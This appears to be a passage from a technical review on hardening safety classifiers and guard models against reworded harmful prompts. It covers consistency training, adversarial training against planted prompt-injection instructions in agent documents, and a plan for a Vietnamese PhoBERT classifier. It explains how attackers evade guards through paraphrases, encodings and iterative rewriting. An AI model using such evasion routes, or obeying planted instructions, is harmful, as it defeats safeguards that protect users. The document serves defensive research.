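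Developers need to check reworded copies before training on them. *INSEP* (2026), which trains a chatbot to refuse harmful prompts rather than training a classifier, rewords prompts by paraphrasing them or translating them into another language and back. It keeps a copy only if one model rates the meaning as unchanged and Llama Guard 3 still classifies it as unsafe. The pool of harmful prompts grew from 1,627 to 5,056. The second check discards harmful rewordings that Llama Guard misses, which may be the most useful ones for training a classifier.

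Some developers report augmenting their training data as a routine step. *AprielGuard* (2025), for example, describes varying a guard model's training texts to make the model less sensitive to superficial changes.

### The same score for every wording

Consistency training teaches a classifier to give the same score to texts that mean the same thing, and it needs no human labels. In *Guarding the Meaning*, Cristina Pinneri and Christos Louizos of Qualcomm AI Research applied it to three families of guard models, each in two sizes. They reworded chatbot answers, not user requests, and tested no encoders, so their results are only indirect evidence about intent classifiers.

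A small language model, Qwen 1.5 4B, answered prompts from ToxiGen, a dataset for detecting hate speech. The same model paraphrased each answer and judged which paraphrases kept the original meaning. Each guard then scored every version from 0 (unsafe) to 1 (safe), with a threshold of 0.5. This scale is the reverse of an intent classifier's. One guard gave 0.98 to one polite refusal and 0.41 to another.

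The table shows the label flip rates as percentages. Pinneri and Louizos called answers with an original score of 0.25 or less "confidently unsafe", those with 0.75 or more "confidently safe", and those in between "ambiguous".

| Guard model | Confidently unsafe | Ambiguous | Confidently safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, 8B | 50.0 | 83.3 | 0.25 |
| Llama Guard 3, 1B | 75.0 | 76.9 | 0.80 |
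| Granite Guardian 3.1, 8B | 60.0 | 23.6 | 0.06 |
| Granite Guardian 3.1, 2B | 35.7 | 48.6 | 0.77 |
| ShieldGemma, 9B | 38.9 | 50.0 | 0.58 |
| ShieldGemma, 2B | 53.1 | 51.4 | 0.49 |

Between 36% and 75% of the confidently unsafe answers flipped, compared with less than 1% of the confidently safe ones. The unsafe groups were probably small. For example, the published 35.71% could be 5 answers out of 14, which would give a 95% interval of about 16% to 61%. At least one of the safe groups must have been far larger, because a rate of 0.06% requires at least about 1,500 answers.

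When rewording a text changes a guard's verdict, the new verdict is sometimes the correct one, as when the guard wrongly marks a polite refusal as unsafe but marks a paraphrase of it as safe.

#### Choosing a target

Training pulls the scores of all *n* texts in a set towards one target, p̂:

$$L = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|p_i-\hat p\right|$$

Here *p*ᵢ is the guard's score for text *i*. The target comes from the guard's own scores, so when those scores conflict, the choice of target determines which one training favours. A guard that gave every text the same score would have zero loss, so consistency alone doesn't show that its scores are accurate.

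The simplest target is the mean. The table shows how it compares with two alternatives for two invented answers, each in five wordings.

| | Five safety scores | Mean | Median | Skew-aware target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 0.10, 0.20, 0.30, 0.95, 0.99 | 0.51 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Answer B | 0.01, 0.05, 0.70, 0.80, 0.90 | 0.49 | 0.70 | 0.80 |

The guard scores answer A as unsafe in three of its five wordings. Two very high scores lift the mean to 0.51, so training towards the mean would train the guard to classify all five as safe. In the study, training towards the mean often produced the lowest flip rates, but it did so by raising scores overall. Some guards no longer scored any answer as confidently unsafe, and accuracy fell. The median is less affected by outliers, but training towards it also lowered accuracy.

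Pinneri and Louizos therefore look at the shape of the scores. They convert each score to log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), which spreads out values near 0 and 1, and calculate a measure of skewness from the quartiles:

$$S = \frac{Q_1+Q_3-2Q_2}{Q_3-Q_1}$$

*Q*₁, *Q*₂ and *Q*₃ are the values below which a quarter, half and three quarters of the log-odds fall. For answer A they are −1.39, −0.85 and 2.94, so *S* is 0.75. A clearly positive *S* means a few wordings scored much safer than the rest, so the target is a low score, such as the 25th percentile. A clearly negative *S* means a few scored much less safe, so the target is a high score, such as the 75th percentile. If the scores are roughly symmetrical, the target is slightly below the middle, at about the 40th percentile.

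The method is conservative for answer A but not for answer B. If B is harmful and the guard recognises this in only two wordings, training teaches it to miss the harm in those two as well. The method makes the guard follow the larger group of its own scores, so the guard must be right about most wordings before training.

#### Gains and failures

The next table gives results before and after training with the skew-aware target. Accuracy is measured on BeaverTails, a set of answers with human safety labels. The styles unseen in training were Shakespearean, legal, melodramatic and pirate language. The calibration error is the average gap between a guard's confidence and its accuracy.

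| Guard model | Average flip rate (%) | Accuracy (%) | Safe answers that flip in unseen styles (%) | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, 8B | 44.5 to 24.7 | 72.5 to 74.5 | 6.5 to 10.0 | 0.26 to 0.18 |
| Llama Guard 3, 1B | 50.9 to 18.2 | 68.7 to 72.0 | 13.3 to 17.0 | 0.28 to 0.19 |
| Granite Guardian 3.1, 8B | 27.9 to 9.1 | 80.8 to 82.9 | 18.9 to 26.9 | 0.09 to 0.13 |
| Granite Guardian 3.1, 2B | 28.4 to 15.2 | 79.9 to 79.8 | 49.4 to 30.3 | 0.05 to 0.09 |
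| ShieldGemma, 9B | 29.8 to 15.7 | 47.7 to 49.1 | 9.7 to 4.0 | 0.48 to 0.44 |
| ShieldGemma, 2B | 35.0 to 6.5 | 48.0 to 49.1 | 11.5 to 10.2 | 0.48 to 0.42 |

Flip rates fell for all six guards, and accuracy rose for five. Accuracy rose by an average of about 1.6 percentage points, which the paper reports as a relative gain of about 2.5%. ShieldGemma became much more consistent but still judged fewer than half of the answers correctly.

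In the unseen styles, all six guards flipped less often on confidently unsafe answers, with Llama Guard 3 8B falling from 58% to 37%. But three of the six flipped more often on confidently safe answers. For an intent classifier, the equivalent would be more false alarms when harmless users write unusually.

The average flip rate exaggerates the change an operator would notice because it weights the three groups equally, so a small group of unsafe answers counts as much as a much larger group of safe ones. The groups also change with training, because they depend on the guard's scores.

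The paper's results for temperature scaling show how much regrouping answers can change the flip rate. Temperature scaling divides every log-odds value by one number, *T*, which the developer chooses using labelled data. With *T* = 5, a score of 0.98 becomes 0.69. No score crosses 0.5, so no verdict changes. Yet ShieldGemma's flip rate in the ambiguous group fell from 50% to 3%, because the group now contained different answers. Regrouping cannot explain the accuracy gains, so they are more convincing evidence that training changed the guards' judgement.

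The check on meaning is another weak point. Pinneri and Louizos tested the judging model on sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity. At its basic setting, only 64% of the pairs it accepted were close enough in meaning. A much stricter setting raised this to 92% but accepted only 6.5% of the suitable pairs. One published example matches a formal statement that people must return to their national jurisdictions with a demand that they go back to their own country. The demand is a familiar insult, so a guard could reasonably score it lower.

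### Training against simulated attacks

Consistency training uses ordinary paraphrases, whereas adversarial training teaches the classifier to correctly label examples meant to mislead it. *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text* (Liu, Ma and Vorobeychik, 2026) tested two forms of adversarial training. Its detector looks for instructions that an attacker has planted in a document, such as a web page or an email, hoping that someone else's AI agent will obey them. It doesn't judge whether the user's own request is harmful. As with Reflex-Guard, training changes only a small classifier that runs on fixed embeddings.

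The detector scores one sentence at a time. Its input combines the sentence's own embedding with a measure of how the sentence changes the embedding of everything around it:

$$\mathbf{x}_j = \big[\,\phi(s_j)\,;\ \phi(q,s)-\phi(q,s_{-j})\,\big]$$

Here φ is the encoder, *s*ⱼ is the sentence, *q* is the user's request, *s* is the whole document and *s*₋ⱼ is the document without that sentence. An instruction to transfer money changes the embedding more in a restaurant review than in a payment reminder, so the second part helps the detector recognise sentences that do not belong.

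Training then minimises a weighted sum of the loss on the original examples and the loss on the misleading ones:

$$L = (1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{original}}+\alpha\,L_{\text{misleading}}$$

The two forms of training differ in how they produce the misleading examples.

The vector-space form changes a malicious sentence's vector instead of its text. It moves each number in the vector by at most a small amount ε, in the direction that most reduces the malicious score, and keeps the label "malicious". In the earlier two-number classifier, with weights (4, −3) and constant −1, a plain harmful request at (0.96, 0.28) scored 0.88. With ε = 0.2, the worst shift moves it to (0.76, 0.48) and lowers the score to 0.65. Training then raises that score. Liu and colleagues set ε at a quarter of the average size of the numbers in each half of the vector. The shifted vectors may not correspond to any possible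 sentence.

The paraphrasing form starts with real text. A language model, prompted to preserve the attacker's goal, rewrote each planted instruction three times in each of seven styles. The team discarded duplicates and unusable replies but does not describe a separate check that the paraphrases kept that goal. The paraphrases were easy to produce because they were not adapted to the detector.

In the main test, an AI agent based on GPT-4o-mini carried out tasks while the detector removed suspicious sentences from the documents. An attacking model rewrote each planted instruction over six rounds, using each attempt's result as feedback. Usefulness is the percentage of tasks the agent completed without an attack. The rows with adversarial training are averages of three runs, and the figures for the lower threshold are averages of the paper's results for each group of tasks.

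| Detector | AgentDojo: usefulness | AgentDojo: successful attacks | AgentDyn: usefulness | AgentDyn: successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.8 | 52.5 | 46.7 | 35.1 |
| No adversarial training, threshold 0.5 | 57.6 | 8.0 | 36.7 | 8.6 |
| No adversarial training, threshold 0.25 | 59.6 | 7.3 | 18.3 | 6.9 |
| Vector-space, α = 0.01 | 49.4 | 4.2 | 24.7 | 6.9 |
| Paraphrasing, α = 0.01 | 50.5 | 3.8 | 26.1 | 6.5 |
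| Vector-space, α = 0.05 | 44.0 | 2.1 | 7.0 | 2.9 |
| Paraphrasing, α = 0.05 | 41.7 | 0.0 | 3.3 | 1.6 |

Most of the protection came from the detector itself. On AgentDojo, a 1% weight on misleading examples roughly halved the remaining successful attacks, and usefulness fell by seven or eight points. A 5% weight on paraphrases stopped every attack, but the agent completed 41.7% of its tasks instead of 57.6%. Liu and colleagues understate this drop by calling it modest.

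AgentDyn is the better test of unfamiliar material, because the team's training data imitated examples from the three groups of AgentDojo tasks used in the test. On AgentDyn, adversarial training with a 5% weight left the agent almost useless. With a 1% weight, it stopped about as many attacks as lowering the threshold did, but the agent completed more tasks (about 25% compared with 18%), so adversarial training does more than shift the threshold.

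It isn't clear how much of the loss in usefulness on AgentDyn comes from the misleading examples. When they had a weight of 0.1%, usefulness fell to about 27%, and slightly more attacks succeeded than with no adversarial training. A weight that small should have little effect, so the extra fine-tuning or differences between runs probably explain part of the fall.

Vector shifts worked nearly as well as paraphrases. They require no paraphrasing tools, which makes them useful for languages that have few, but all the tests were in English. The best weight varied by subject. Stopping more attacks involved a small trade-off on the banking tasks and a large one on tasks involving the software platform GitHub, so the weight, like a threshold, needs to be set for each use.

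### Applying the methods to PhoBERT

None of these experiments used PhoBERT, so what follows is inference. A developer would need Vietnamese rewordings of malicious requests, a check that the rewordings preserve the original meaning, and similar-looking benign requests reworded in the same ways.

Several Vietnamese resources could help with the rewordings. *A Large-Scale Benchmark for Vietnamese Sentence Paraphrases* (Nguyen and Nguyen, 2025) provides 1.2 million pairs of sentences and their paraphrases. A developer could use them to fine-tune the Vietnamese text-generating model released in *BARTpho* (Tran, Le and Nguyen, 2021). *PhoMT* (Doan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2021) provides 3.02 million matched Vietnamese and English sentences, which could be used to train a program to reword requests by translating them into English and back.

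Both methods are likely to produce tidy sentences, but simple rules can remove the accents from some copies and add abbreviations and English words to others. Deleting words at random is a bad idea because it could remove "không" ("not") or the victim marker "bị". The developer should run the word segmenter after rewording, just as on the live service, because missing accents may change which syllables it joins.

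The meaning check has to work in Vietnamese. HaloGuard's developers used a second language model to reject translations that softened a harmful request. In a trial with Amharic, this model rejected 29 of 30 translations that passed other accuracy checks, including manual review. Vietnamese is better represented in most models' training data, but a developer should still test the checking model on a few hundred pairs labelled by Vietnamese speakers. These should include changes to negation and to family terms such as "em", which can shift the danger from the writer to someone else. Reviewers should read every self-harm pair, since there will be few of them and a mistake could teach the classifier to treat a disclosure as a request for a method.

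Benign look-alikes need to be reworded in the same ways as the harmful requests. If only harmful requests appear without accents, PhoBERT may learn to flag anyone who omits accents when typing quickly. Rewording 1,000 harmful requests and 1,000 look-alikes five times each would give 12,000 texts, including the originals. All versions of a request and its look-alike should be on the same side of the train/test split, as should translations.

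Labelled requests don't need the skew-aware target. The label already gives the correct score for each copy, and ordinary cross-entropy pulls all of them towards it. Consistency training would be more useful for real messages that nobody has labelled, added to the usual loss with a weight λ:

$$L_{\text{total}} = L_{\text{labelled}}+\lambda\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|p_i-\hat p\right|$$

If *p* is the combined score for the harmful categories, a high score means danger, so the percentiles have to be reversed. For a set with a few unusually low scores, the conservative choice is the 75th percentile instead of the 25th. Because the target comes from PhoBERT's own scores, this step should come only after the classifier does well on labelled Vietnamese requests.

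Adversarial training in vector space would take the least computation to add to a classifier on frozen PhoBERT vectors, since the developer only has to shift 768 numbers per request. Fine-tuning PhoBERT changes the vectors during training, a case that the experiments by Liu and colleagues do not cover. The size of the shift, ε, needs care because training also raises the score of any look-alike whose vector lies within ε of a harmful request's. A developer can measure the distances between harmful requests and their look-alikes and keep ε below most of them.

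### Rewordings that come after training

The main objection to all this is that attackers can invent forms that the training data lack. The standard remedies Fomin tried mostly failed on datasets absent from training. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* reports a similar problem with new prompts. The steadiest guard model scored 6.5 points lower on newly written prompts than on public ones, and another fell from 64.8% to 24.1%.

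The encoder that Lee and colleagues trained with 100,000 extra requests still did badly on harmful requests written in a numeric character code, with an AUPRC below 0.5. After further fine-tuning on 25 encoded examples mixed with the original training data, its AUPRC rose above 0.9 on the encoded requests and stayed above 0.8 on the ordinary WildGuardMix test. The gain on encoded requests may be overstated, because the 25 examples were all harmful and came from the dataset used for the encoded test. The encoder could have learned to flag the code itself, including harmless messages written in it.

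Some evidence suggests that hardening also helps against forms outside the training data. The guards in *Guarding the Meaning* changed their verdicts less often on unsafe answers in four new styles, though some changed them more often on safe answers. Liu and colleagues' detector resisted an attacking model whose rewritten instructions it had never seen, but the agent became less useful. Someone with a strong motive could also try more than six rounds of rewriting.

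Training can still make a classifier harder to evade. Suppose that each rewording of a harmful request has an independent 18% chance of getting through, and that training lowers this to 6%. The average number of attempts needed then rises from about 6 to 17, which gives an operator who monitors accounts many more flagged messages to notice before a request gets through. But someone who makes 20 attempts still has a 71% chance of at least one success, down from 98%.

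Better calibration is a weaker reason for hardening. In *Guarding the Meaning*, the training improved calibration for four of the six guards, but calibration error grew by nearly half for the larger Granite Guardian and almost doubled for the smaller one, which had been the best calibrated. For Llama Guard 3 8B, temperature scaling alone lowered the error from 0.26 to 0.17, slightly more than the training did, and the two together lowered it to 0.12. An operator who mainly wants trustworthy scores should try temperature scaling before retraining.

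The extra work for attackers also lasts only while each has to find a wording alone. Once someone publishes a template that works, everyone else can get through on the first attempt. The operator then has to find the template, write harmful and harmless examples that use it, and retrain. This is easier with a small encoder than with a large guard model. In Lee and colleagues' test, updating the encoder took half as long as updating Llama Guard 3.
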